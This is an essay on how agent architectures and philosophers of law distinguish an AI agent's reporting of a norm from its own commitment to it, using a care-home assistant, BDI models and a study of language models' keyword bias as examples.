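Castelfranchi explains the third step through a more general idea, goal adoption. Agent x adopts a goal p from agent y if x has the goal p because x believes that y has it. In a tidied version of his notation:

```
Goal-adopt(x, y, p)  =  R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))
```

The R stands for "relativised", which means that x keeps the goal only because, and as long as, x holds the belief. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, give the example of somebody who wants to go to the beach tomorrow because she expects sun. If she stops expecting sun, she no longer wants to go. Similarly, the assistant would want a nurse to hear of Maria's fall because it believes the manager wants this. If the manager withdraws the rule and the programmer updates the record, the goal lapses without anyone having to remove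 it. But if the programmer recorded the rule wrongly, the assistant will pursue a goal that nobody has.

Castelfranchi admits in a footnote that his definition is too broad, because it also covers imitation. A man who wants a sports car because his neighbour wants one fits the definition, but he isn't doing anything for his neighbour. Castelfranchi suggests that x should instead have the goal that y gets what y wants. The definition needs a further change to cover norms, because the manager wants something from whoever fills a certain role, not from one particular machine. The assistant has to believe that it fills the role before it can apply her general goal to itself.

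People adopt each other's goals for many reasons. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. He thinks norms are different, because whoever issues one wants people to follow it for a particular reason. In his example, a pregnant woman on a bus claims a seat as her right. If the man sitting there gets off because the bus has reached his stop, she has the seat, but he hasn't acknowledged her right to it. The same is true if he stands up out of pity or fear, or because she offers him two dollars. Similarly, a general wants the soldiers' reason for obeying an order to be that it came from the right person. On this view, sanctions are for people who wouldn't obey for that reason.

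The soldiers don't need to share the general's purpose, or even know it. A mother tells her son to brush his teeth because she wants to prevent decay. He brushes them to obey her and make her happy, and may never have heard of decay.

Probably not every authority cares this much about motives. The care-home manager would probably be satisfied if a nurse reached Maria, whatever made the assistant send the alert. But motives affect what an agent does when circumstances change. An assistant that alerts nurses only because the manager checks the log might stop when the log breaks. Castelfranchi also accepts that people follow many norms without thinking about them. Drivers stop at red lights by habit, and may think about the rule only when an ambulance comes up behind them and they have to decide whether to break it.

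### An assistant that knows its duty

Suppose the care-home assistant has the beliefs but not the step that follows them. In the style of AgentSpeak, where `!` marks a goal, the relevant part of its program is:

```
obligatory(manager, assistant, alert(R)) :- fallen(R).

+asks(P, duty(A)) : obligatory(manager, assistant, A)
   <- say(P, "Yes, the manager requires it").

+!alert(R) <- .send(nurse, tell, fallen(R)).
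```

Maria falls in the corridor, and the camera adds `fallen(maria)` to the assistant's beliefs. A visitor asks whether the assistant has to alert a nurse. The query succeeds, and the assistant answers, "Yes, the manager requires it." But no nurse comes, because the plan for alerting one, in the last line, starts only when the assistant has the goal `alert(maria)`, and nothing in the program creates that goal.

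A programmer who checked the assistant's beliefs would find no mistake. With a rule for detecting breaches, the assistant could even report, correctly, that it was breaking the manager's rule. But it hasn't decided to break the rule, because it never reached the point of deciding. Andrighetto and colleagues call normative beliefs "necessary but insufficient conditions" for compliance. Here, the missing condition is one line:

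```
+fallen(R) : obligatory(manager, assistant, alert(R)) <- !alert(R).
```

When the assistant comes to believe that somebody has fallen, and the manager's code requires an alert, this plan creates the goal. The line mentions the manager, so a similar rule from the hospital next door would not create one.

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues build the link into the logic itself. Their deontic cognitive event calculus, a formal language for reasoning about what agents believe, intend and ought to do, has a rule of inference with three premises:

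```
The agent believes that condition C holds.
The agent believes that it ought to do A if C holds.
The agent ought to do A if C holds.
---------------------------------------------------
The agent knows that it intends to do A.
```

The last premise is about the obligation itself, so the rule doesn't produce an intention when an agent mistakenly believes it has a duty. This safeguard is sensible in theory, but an agent can't check its beliefs about its duties against the duties themselves, so in a working program someone has to supply that premise. The rule also goes directly from obligation to intention, so an agent that satisfies the premises can't consider the norm and decline to follow it. Castelfranchi, by contrast, holds that something is a norm only if people can violate it.

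### Obligations next to desires

The BOID architecture of Broersen and colleagues, in which beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires compete, allows an agent to decline to act on an obligation. It keeps obligations and desires in separate components and ranks the components by the order of the letters in the agent type's name. Obligations override intentions and desires in a BOID agent but come last in a BDIO agent.

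The ranking only resolves conflicts. When nothing conflicts with an obligation, even a BDIO agent acts on it, so the architecture has no separate stage at which the agent accepts or rejects a norm.

In *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, Criado, Argente and colleagues criticise BOID for treating norms as static. The designer programs the obligations in advance, and the agent can't acquire new ones. The relation between the components is also static, so however often an agent obeys an obligation, the obligation keeps the same rank and never becomes something the agent wants. Criado and colleagues draw on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, for an alternative in which norms can become desires. BOID's designers, however, wanted to resolve conflicts between motives, and a fixed ranking may be enough for that.

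Criado and colleagues describe agents that acquire norms in one component and decide whether to act on them in another. They call the acquisition "objective" because the agent considers only what it knows about the world, not its goals. The agent gives each instance of a norm a degree between 0 and 1, which combines the evidence that the norm is active with the agent's motive for complying. It then looks for the set of beliefs and norm instances that fit together best, and ignores the instances outside that set. Rules that connect the components turn the remaining obligations into desires and the remaining prohibitions into aversions.

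The way the degree combines evidence and motive can make an agent want to follow a norm it should reject. Criado and colleagues describe an egoist agent that accepts only norms that serve its goals, so its motive for any other norm is 0. But if the designer weights evidence and motive equally, the program averages them, and such a norm gets a degree of 0.5 when it is certainly active. Unless the coherence check removes the instance, the egoist then has a moderately strong desire to comply.

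Their fuller architecture, the one with the firefighter who must abort a rescue that has become too risky, avoids this by making willingness a separate condition. The firefighter thinks that he has a 50% chance of surviving if he aborts and a 25% chance of saving one more victim if he continues. He values his own life and the victims' lives equally, at 1, and doesn't care about aborting or continuing as such, so those have a value of 0. For each option, the program averages the values of the consequences, weighted by their probabilities:

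```
obey (abort):         (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1)  / (1 + 0.5)   =  0.33
violate (continue):   (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.25)  =  0.20
willingness to obey:  0.33 − 0.20                      =  0.13
```

Criado and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so he adopts the norm. The strength of his new desire also depends on the norm's relevance, which is its importance (0.64) times his certainty that the rescue is risky (0.5) times his certainty that he is acting as a firefighter (1). The relevance is therefore 0.32, and multiplying it by 0.13 gives a desire of about 0.04. This weak desire is enough to make him drop his intention to continue, and he leaves the building.

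If the victim were closer, so that the chance of saving her was also 50%, his willingness would fall to 0. He would carry on with the rescue, although the norm would still be in force and its relevance would still be 0.32. His beliefs about what the fire service requires would stay the same, and only his adoption of the norm would change.

The example includes no sanction or reward, so his willingness depends entirely on whose lives he expects to save. The norm's importance affects how strong his desire is, but not whether he forms one. By Castelfranchi's standard, he isn't really obeying the norm, because he would ignore it whenever it didn't suit his other aims.

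*A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model* (Tufis and Ganascia, 2014) builds on the earlier of these two designs and is more explicit about the gap between believing that a norm exists and acting on it. When the agent detects a norm in force, it stores the norm but "has not yet adhered to it". Before adhering to it, the agent checks whether the norm is consistent with its other norms and its current intentions. The paper's example comes from a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a household robot tells a neglectful mother that her baby, Travis, may die without love. She swears at the robot and tells it to love the baby itself.

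The robot's design forbids it to love Travis, but it now has an obligation to do so. It knows that Travis will eat only if somebody shows him love. It compares the worst consequences of each option, breaks the prohibition and starts imitating a loving parent. The example depends heavily on the first step of Castelfranchi's path, because most people who overheard the mother would think she was losing her temper, not issuing a norm. Tufis and Ganascia have the robot treat every such message as coming from a trusted authority, and leave better ways of recognising norms for future work.

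### Obeying after the punishments stop

Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish three normative beliefs: that a norm exists, that it applies to certain agents, and that obeying or breaking it brings rewards or punishments. An agent usually forms the goal of complying because of the third belief, since it expects to be punished otherwise. Once an agent has internalised a norm, that goal depends only on the belief that the norm exists.

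Their program, EMIL-I-A, begins by calculating whether obeying a norm is to its advantage. It internalises the norm once the norm is salient enough, meaning that it seems important and active in the agent's society, and the calculation has given the same result more than a set number of times. It then complies without calculating. It continues to track the norm's salience, though, and goes back to calculating if the norm appears to be dying out.

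To test this, Andrighetto and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents. In each round, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The norm was to cooperate. Punishing a defector reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 unit and the defector's by 4. Ten agents also taught the norm by sending messages. The others were either EMIL-I-A agents or agents that did not represent norms and repeated whichever action had earned them the highest payoff.

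In one experiment, punishment became impossible after step 600, by which time the EMIL-I-A agents had typically internalised the norm. An agent that was still calculating would defect once it put the chance of punishment at 30% or less. In populations with many EMIL-I-A agents, cooperation remained stable without punishment. In populations with few, the other agents began to defect, the norm lost salience, and the EMIL-I-A agents started calculating again.

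The simulation shows that a program can keep following a norm after the sanctions that taught it have ended, but it is less clear that the program does so for the norm's own sake. Andrighetto and colleagues object to an earlier account by the modeller Joshua Epstein, in which internalising a norm means learning not to think about it. EMIL-I-A also stops thinking about the norm, although it can start again. Neither of its conditions requires a motive other than fear of punishment. An agent's own cooperation also raises its estimate of the norm's salience, so cooperating out of fear helps lead it to cooperate without fear. That is a plausible way to acquire a habit. Castelfranchi regards such habits as shortcuts that normally rest on an earlier recognition of the norm and its authority. EMIL-I-A recognises the norm but has little respect for its authority.

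### Riding without a ticket on purpose

An agent that decides to break a norm differs from one that never considered it, even if both behave the same way. Winikoff and colleagues published a method in 2026 that is meant to express this difference in ordinary BDI languages by turning each norm into a goal with plans for obeying and ignoring it. They want an agent to be able to break a norm knowingly, add steps to a plan to comply, and choose a different plan because of the burden a norm would impose. None of the earlier systems in their comparison does all of this on an unmodified BDI platform. JaCaMo, for example, notifies an agent of a new obligation but has no mechanism for reasoning about it.

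In their example, an agent has to get to work. It can drive at a cost of 2, share a ride at a cost of 3, take the train, or, if the office is close, walk. Train passengers need a ticket, which costs 1, and the agent puts the risk of a fine at 1.5. It prefers faster options, and the cheapest among equally fast ones. If it values sustainability, the train counts as being as fast as a car.

The agent also multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects its attitude to paying for public services. With a factor of 0.5, the perceived cost of the ticket is 0.5, which is less than the fine, while a factor of 2 raises it to 2, which is more than the fine.

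| The agent's situation | Factor for the ticket | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Has a car, doesn't value sustainability | Makes no difference | Drives |
| Values sustainability and is glad to support public transport | 0.5 | Buys a ticket and takes the train |
| Values sustainability but resents paying for public transport | 2 | Takes the train without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, has a car that is very cheap to run | 1 | Drives |

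In the last row, the agent would have taken the train if there had been no norm about tickets. The norm changes the agent's choice of transport, even though the agent neither buys a ticket nor takes the train without one.

All this depends on the developer linking the norm to the agent's plans by hand. The developer has to find the point in the plans where the norm becomes relevant and make the agent consider it there, for instance by adding the goal `!norm1` just before the agent goes to the station. Without that goal, an agent that chooses the train also rides without a ticket, but it does so without considering the norm. The developer also supplies the costs and the preferences.

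This agent is in some ways the reverse of the assistant that left Maria on the floor. Its plans take the norm into account, but the running program no longer contains the norm itself. The agent could therefore buy a ticket every morning and be unable to tell an inspector what the rule is.

### An ambulance behind and perhaps a cyclist alongside

The logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni represents norms and beliefs about norms separately, so it can describe an agent that is unaware of its duty. Their example is a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. One norm, with a violation weight of 1, requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. Another, with a violation weight of 2, forbids moving right if there is a cyclist on that side. The car believes, correctly, that the emergency vehicle is coming and that both norms exist. It has no belief about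 whether there is a cyclist on its right.

If a cyclist is there, moving right is forbidden, but the car doesn't believe this because it doesn't know the cyclist is there. An agent can also miss a norm because it doesn't know the rule. Suppose a stricter rule forbids moving right whenever the car can't rule out a cyclist. The rule and the car's uncertainty together imply that moving right is forbidden, but they don't imply that the car believes this unless it also believes that the rule exists.

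The car has two options, and the total weight of the norms it would break depends on the cyclist:

| Option | If there is a cyclist | If there is no cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni have the car choose the option whose worst case is least bad, given its beliefs, so it stays put at a cost of 1. If a cyclist is alongside, this is also the best choice given the facts. If the lane is empty, the best choice is to move right at no cost, and by staying put the car holds up the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

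They consider it unrealistic to assume the best case and unjustified to average, because the possibilities may not be equally likely. But a car with a decent estimate of the chance that a cyclist is there could use that estimate. Endangering a cyclist has a weight of 2, so the expected penalty for moving right is twice that chance, and moving right would be better whenever the chance was below 50%. Some people would still want the car to wait, which suggests that the weight is too low.

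Engesser and Ciabattoni also show how to make the two perspectives agree. They rewrite the norms so that the conditions concern the car's own beliefs, and give each norm a weight of 1. The car must now move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist. An uncertain car breaks no norm by staying put, even if the lane is empty. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best decision given the agent's beliefs is then also the best in fact, provided that its beliefs are accurate and each option is consistent with the stated facts and norms.

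The rewriting makes the problem easier to compute, but it changes the rule. The emergency vehicle is still stuck behind a car that could have moved. If the traffic code requires drivers to give way, with no further condition, a designer who stores the rewritten version has misreported the code. A designer with authority over the car's rules can adopt the rewritten version as a new norm, which may be fairer because complying with it doesn't depend on facts the car can't see.

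In this framework, the step from belief to action lies outside the logic. The designer lists the relevant norms, gives each a positive weight and has the car minimise the total. The car might believe that a taxi company requires its own vehicles to keep left, but if the designer leaves that norm off the list, the belief doesn't affect what the car does.

### One more stored rule

The link may not be enough to make a norm the agent's own. The assistant at first only reported the manager's rule about falls, and the rule began to shape its goals after the programmer added one line. But the programmer wrote that line too and stored it in the same file. A sceptic could therefore describe it as another rule in somebody's code, namely the designer's rule that the assistant should do what the manager requires when a resident falls. On that description, the assistant has the manager's code and the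 designer's code on file without having any commitment of its own.

The link the programmer added is a plan, so the sceptic is wrong to treat it as the same kind of entry as the rest. When somebody falls, the program runs the plan and creates a goal, whether or not anyone asks what the assistant is supposed to do. Maria would still be on the floor if the programmer had instead stored the fact `follows(assistant, manager)`, because that would only have added another report.

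This answer shows that the link does something a stored report can't, but it doesn't show that the norm belongs to the assistant. A hard-wired plan that alerts a nurse after every fall, with no mention of the manager, would also run. Castelfranchi wouldn't count that as following a norm, because the assistant couldn't do anything else. The added line is more flexible, since it stops working when the manager withdraws her rule, but the assistant still has no choice while the rule is in force.

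The more elaborate architectures do leave a choice, but the sceptic can raise the same objection about whatever settles it. A BOID agent's designer usually chooses the ranking, and the commuting agent's developer writes its preferences. In their earlier design, Criado and colleagues leave the weights to the designer and describe this as a limitation, because the agent can't adapt them to a changing environment. EMIL-I-A leaves the least to the designer. Two identical copies of the program can end up with different norms because one interacted with cooperators and the other with defectors, though somebody still chose the thresholds.

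People don't choose their starting points either. Castelfranchi describes a mother who answers her child's "Why?" with "It is not allowed; and that's all!" and so teaches the child to treat some rules as binding without a further reason. If a disposition that came from someone else could never be one's own, people would have very few commitments of their own. So the fact that a designer wrote the link from belief to action doesn't by itself show that the disposition isn't the agent's own.

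Unlike the care-home assistant, the child can come to care about the rule in ways her mother never arranged. She may defend it when her friends mock it, or decide at fifteen that it was silly and give it up. The assistant's goal of alerting a nurse comes from the added line. If the programmer deleted that line, the assistant would go back to answering questions about its duty and would not alert a nurse when Maria lay in the corridor. It has no other goal that would lead it to ask for the line back.

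## What separates an agent's own commitment from a report

A visitor picks up a folder of medical records from the nurses' desk, and the care-home assistant says, "You may not see that." The assistant has grounds for saying this because its rule base contains the manager's rule that visitors may not see medical records. But the sentence could be a report of the manager's rule, advice from the standpoint of someone who accepts the rule, or an expression of a norm the assistant itself holds.

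In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes using a rule from reporting it. In the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he contrasts "It is the law that …" with "In England they recognize as law …". Hart calls the first an internal statement, in which the speaker applies a standard for what counts as law that she accepts but doesn't mention. An umpire who calls "Out" similarly applies the rules of cricket without remarking that cricketers follow them. Hart calls the second an external statement, which an observer can make even if she rejects English law.

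The standard in the care home might be that whatever the manager lays down is a rule of the home. A nurse who accepts that standard can say "You may not see that" as an internal statement even if she would have argued against the ban on seeing records.

Some external statements describe only behaviour and leave out whether anyone accepts the rule. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart imagines somebody who watches a traffic light and learns only that cars usually stop when it turns red. The observer treats the light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, whereas the drivers treat it as a reason to stop. Carpentier (2023), in *Legal Statements*, calls purely behavioural descriptions "radical" and descriptions of what people accept "moderate". The assistant can report more than Hart's observer can, because it has a record of the rule. Its report would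 be a norm-proposition about the manager's code.

Moral words can also serve as reports. R. M. Hare pointed out in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that a speaker may say you "ought" to do something and mean only that other people's standards require it. He called this an "inverted commas" use, because the speaker alludes to a value judgment without making one. The word sounds the same in either use, so the visitor can't tell from the assistant's words whether it is making a value judgment or only alluding to one.

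### Advice from a borrowed standpoint

Joseph Raz thought that some statements were neither reports nor endorsements, and he called them detached. *Detached Statements* (McBride 2017) discusses two of his examples. In one, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." In the other, a Catholic expert in Rabbinical law tells an Orthodox Jewish friend what he should do. Neither adviser shares the outlook behind the advice, but each gives the friend an answer to a practical question, and the friend can act on it. The assistant's remark would also be detached if the person with the folder were a new volunteer who wanted to follow the rules.

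It's disputed whether detached statements differ from reports. Hart offered Kelsen a related example, which Carpentier retells. A German officer in a prison camp orders "Stehen Sie auf!", and a translator tells the prisoners, "Stand up!" The translator uses the words of command without giving the command. Bulygin objected that a translation doesn't describe the original, unless "stand up" means "the officer said 'stand up'", in which case it is just a report.

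McBride instead reads the dinner-party remark as a requirement on the friend: "You ought: if you intend to follow vegetarianism, not to eat this dish." The "ought" covers the whole conditional, so the friend can satisfy it by not eating the dish or by giving up vegetarianism. If the "ought" covered only the second half, intending something would create a duty, and someone who intended to be a serial killer would have a duty to murder people.

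A programmer probably doesn't need a separate kind of entry for detached statements. Carpentier notes that the category is unnecessary if a valid rule is one that belongs to a certain system, since anyone can say that a rule belongs to a system without being committed to it. An agent can use the same record, `forbids(manager, A)`, both to report to an inspector and to advise a volunteer.

### Accepting a norm

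Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) gives the fullest account of expressing a norm of one's own. On his view, calling an act wrong expresses a state of mind, the acceptance of norms about when people should feel guilty for what they do and when others should be angry with them. A person who accepts a norm tends to act and feel as it prescribes, and is prepared to avow it when people discuss what to do.

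Gibbard also describes people in the grip of a norm they don't accept. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. Gibbard suggests that many of them accepted that they should stop but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation.

Accepting a rule need not involve moral approval, though Raz thought that sincerely accepting law did. As Carpentier explains, Raz regarded people who accept a law only for their own purposes as insincere. Hart replied that judges can apply the law because the settled practice of their office requires it. His weaker standard is fairer to the assistant, since we would count a nurse as accepting the rule about records without asking whether she finds it morally binding.

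### Two assistants with the same rules

Suppose the care home has two assistants, North and South, with identical rule bases, so they answer every query about norms in the same way. The programmer then keeps the rules fixed and changes one other thing at a time, to see which differences would make us say that only North is committed to keeping records private.

An effect on action is some evidence that an agent is committed to a norm, but it isn't enough to establish it. North refuses to display records to visitors, while South says that displaying them is forbidden and then displays them. South doesn't turn its belief into a goal, and certainly looks less committed. But a locked filing cabinet also keeps visitors away from the records, and Milgram's participants acted on norms that, on Gibbard's reading, they didn't accept. Hart also describes people who reject the rules and obey only when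 they expect trouble otherwise.

**Persistence.** Now suppose both assistants refuse to display records, and the manager who issued the rule retires. When South plans, it checks whether the person who issued a rule still works there, so it starts displaying records the next morning. North keeps refusing. It treats the manager's authority as belonging to her office, while South treats it as hers personally. Hart's *Sovereign and Subject* describes a similar difference, using a king called Rex who dies and whose son, Rex II, begins to give orders. The people's habit of obeying Rex gives his son no right to make law. But if they accept a rule about who succeeds to the throne, the son's first order can be law before anyone has obeyed it.

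Repeal is harder to interpret. If the new manager drops the ban and North stops refusing, North may still be committed to doing what the manager's office requires. If North goes on refusing, it may hold the norm independently of any manager, or it may just have an old copy of the rules. To tell which, the programmer has to check whether North has registered the repeal.

**Criticism of others.** A nurse leaves a folder open where visitors can read it. Both assistants keep their own screens blank, but only North tells the nurse to put the folder away. Hart's chess players similarly have views about how everybody should move the queen. They criticise other players' mistakes and accept criticism of their own as justified. Castelfranchi makes the related point that people who adopt a norm for a whole group are disappointed, not merely surprised, when somebody breaks it.

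North might still only be reporting that the nurse is breaking the manager's rule. A visitor who thought the rule absurd could point out the same thing. Criticism isn't necessary for commitment either, since many vegetarians never criticize others for eating meat.

**Disagreement.** The hospital's assistant says that visitors may see records. South stores this as the hospital's rule, so it doesn't conflict with the manager's rule. North treats it as a challenge to its own view, asks for reasons, and then either changes that view or maintains that visitors shouldn't see records at the hospital either.

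Reports can conflict too, as when two clerks disagree about what the manager said, but her written notice would settle that. Two nurses who agree on every word of both codes can still disagree about whether Omar's sister should see his notes. Such disagreement is probably the most telling mark of an agent's own commitment, because an agent that only reports codes has nothing left to dispute once everyone agrees on what they say. It is also close to the centre of Gibbard's account, in which people work out together which norms to accept.

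**Response to a breach.** The camera misses a visitor, and both assistants display Omar's notes in front of her. Both later infer from their logs that they broke the rule. South stores this conclusion and continues as before. North tells Omar and the manager what happened, and from then on checks the corridor twice before displaying anything.

Hart counts self-criticism among the signs that somebody accepts a rule. Castelfranchi goes further and describes guilt as the goal of punishing wrongdoers turned on oneself, where self-reproach is already part of the punishment. North needn't feel anything to meet Hart's standard, since Hart holds that feelings of compulsion are neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding rule. A thermostat also corrects itself, but only in response to the present temperature. By the time North tells Omar, the visitor has left and the screen is blank, so North is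 responding to something it did earlier.

### The amoralist

The programmer now gives South every mark of commitment except an effect on what it does. South tells nurses to put folders away, argues with the hospital's assistant and apologises to Omar, but then it shows the next visitor whatever she asks for.

South's human counterpart is the amoralist, who sincerely judges an act wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. The philosopher David Brink used the amoralist in 1986 to argue against internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. If amoralists are possible, a lack of motivation doesn't show that someone is only reporting other people's norms.

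Hare's inverted-commas reading is one reply. When the amoralist says that lying is "wrong", she may mean only that most people condemn it. This works for somebody who repeats conventional opinions. But an amoralist might also conclude, against everybody she knows, that eating fish is wrong, and still eat it. In that case, there is no obvious code that she could be reporting.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), defends a form of internalism by comparing the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses a machine to apply colour words reliably. We can doubt whether she fully understands "red", and Smith thinks we can also doubt whether the amoralist makes real moral judgments. The comparison fits South well, because South applies "forbidden" reliably by matching inputs to stored rules. It is less persuasive for a person who used to act on her moral judgments and has stopped.

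A nurse with depression may be sure that she ought to ring her father and yet feel no inclination to do it for weeks. It would be odd to say that her judgment has turned into a report of other people's opinions. A more reasonable test is therefore whether a judgment normally motivates the agent, with some explanation when it doesn't. South fails this test because it never acts on its verdicts and has no such explanation.

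The amoralist, who makes moral judgments without being motivated by them, is a bigger problem for motivation as a test of judgment than as a test of commitment. Someone who says every week that she ought to visit her mother, but never feels any inclination to go, may be sincere, though few people would call her committed to visiting. If she is sincere but not committed, then an agent can make its own judgment, rather than just report someone else's, without being committed to acting on it.

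### Keeping sources apart

Programmers can prevent one party's norms from being mistaken for another's in several ways. The simplest is a label naming the issuer, such as `manager` or `hospital`. Another is a separate context for each person's views, like the partition that holds Karli's rules in SocialBot. Olson and colleagues call these contexts "microtheories" and arrange them in a hierarchy, so one can inherit everything in another. The care home could keep shared facts, such as who lives in which room, in one microtheory. Separate microtheories for the manager, Maria and Omar would inherit those facts without inheriting each other's views.

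Inheritance between contexts needs care because it can hide whose prohibition a statement expresses. If the assistant's own working context inherited from the manager's context, the manager's prohibition would appear there as a plain statement that showing records is impermissible, with nothing to mark it as hers.

Belief operators can also record what one agent thinks about another's beliefs:

```
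Bel(assistant, forbids(manager, see(sister, records)))
Bel(assistant, Bel(sister, permits(manager, see(sister, records))))
```

According to these lines, the assistant believes that the manager forbids Omar's sister to see the records, and that the sister believes the manager permits it. Her belief would explain why she reached for the folder. The assistant could then correct her mistake instead of treating her as someone who ignores the rules. The assistant could also be wrong about the manager's code or about what the sister thinks.

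With sources stored like this, it is tempting to record the assistant's own commitments under one more label:

```
forbids(self, see(visitor, records)).
```

But `self` is just another constant in the same position as `manager` and `hospital`. If the assistant's plans check only the manager's rules, the new line changes only what the assistant says when asked about its own norms.

Suppose the plans do check `self`. The programmer could still swap the words `self` and `hospital` throughout the program, in both the plans and the rules, and the assistant would refuse the same visitors for the same stored reasons. Only the name it gave when citing a source would change. The plans produce the behaviour, and the label is only used to look up the right entries.

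Read as a report, the line can also be false. It attributes a norm to the assistant, which is wrong if the assistant shows records to anyone who asks, never objects when others do, and makes no amends. A man who calls himself discreet but repeats everybody's secrets misdescribes himself in the same way.

### Whether the pattern is enough

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. They would say that a commitment requires more than a label, but nothing beyond the right pattern of these relations. On this view, North holds the norm if North refuses visitors, keeps refusing when the manager is away, criticises lapses, argues with those who disagree and makes amends. Hart's account of accepting a rule is similar in one respect, because it requires the attitude to show itself in criticism,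 demands and acknowledgements.

One could object that a programmer could easily write North's five behaviours as five plans. The functionalist can reply that five plans are not yet the right pattern. Suppose the kitchen staff pin a list of meals beside the dining-room door, with "diabetic" next to Omar's name. A nurse who cared about residents' privacy would probably take the list down, or at least ask whether it should be there. North's camera registers the list, but North does nothing because the list isn't a medical record and none of North's plans mentions meals.

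On this reply, a commitment has to extend to cases nobody prepared for and connect with the agent's other beliefs and aims. This standard is demanding but testable, and North fails it. A critic could still object that an agent might pass and yet not care about Omar, because nothing would matter to it. The functionalist would ask what difference such caring could make beyond the pattern. This is a general dispute about minds, and testing how an agent handles medical records is unlikely to resolve it.

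### Language models and the word "must"

Language models can respond to cases like the kitchen list without a separate plan for each. A model that has the manager's policy in its instructions can report what the policy forbids and apply it to the list. One could test for a commitment by replacing the policy with one that lets visitors read everything and checking whether the model still objects. An objection would show some independence from the manager, though the model might be following its developer's rules instead.

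The wording of a sentence can also affect whether a model classifies it as expressing an obligation. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took about 440 everyday sentences that they considered free of obligation, such as one about a parent putting protein powder in her daughter's shake. They made versions with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning roughly that it expressed an obligation. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

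| Model | Without the added words | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% |
| Gemma 9B | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 2% | 88% |

Only the two OpenAI models reached the figure of over 90% given in the paper's summary. "Must" had the largest average effect and "have to" the smallest. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

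Park and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate pairs of sentences with and without "must". For everyday sentences, adding "must" raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. The two increases aren't strictly comparable, because people used a scale from 1 to 5 and GPT-4o's lower score falls outside it. People also saw some obligation in sentences without "must" when these described the duties of a role, such as a dog walker's, rating them 3.11 on average, while GPT-4o gave them 0.30.

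If a model read the care home's policy in the same way, it might report "Visitors should try the garden in spring" as a duty and miss the prohibition in "Records stay in the office". Either mistake would make its report of the manager's code false.

However, the results depend heavily on the question. A sentence containing "ought to" is arguably deontic, so some of the models' answers are defensible. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences. The added words also made little difference in 110 scenarios about conflicts, such as one where a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank but has a family emergency. Showing the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason reduced the average share of everyday sentences they classified as obligations from 88% to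 28%.

None of these questions tests whether a model distinguishes "the policy forbids it" from "it is wrong". A direct test would use policies that differ from ordinary morality. For example, a policy might forbid visitors to compliment the curtains but permit them to read residents' records aloud in the dining room. A model that distinguished the two would say that complimenting the curtains is forbidden but not wrong, and that reading the records aloud is permitted but wrong. Even then, it might be using "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report what most people would call wrong.
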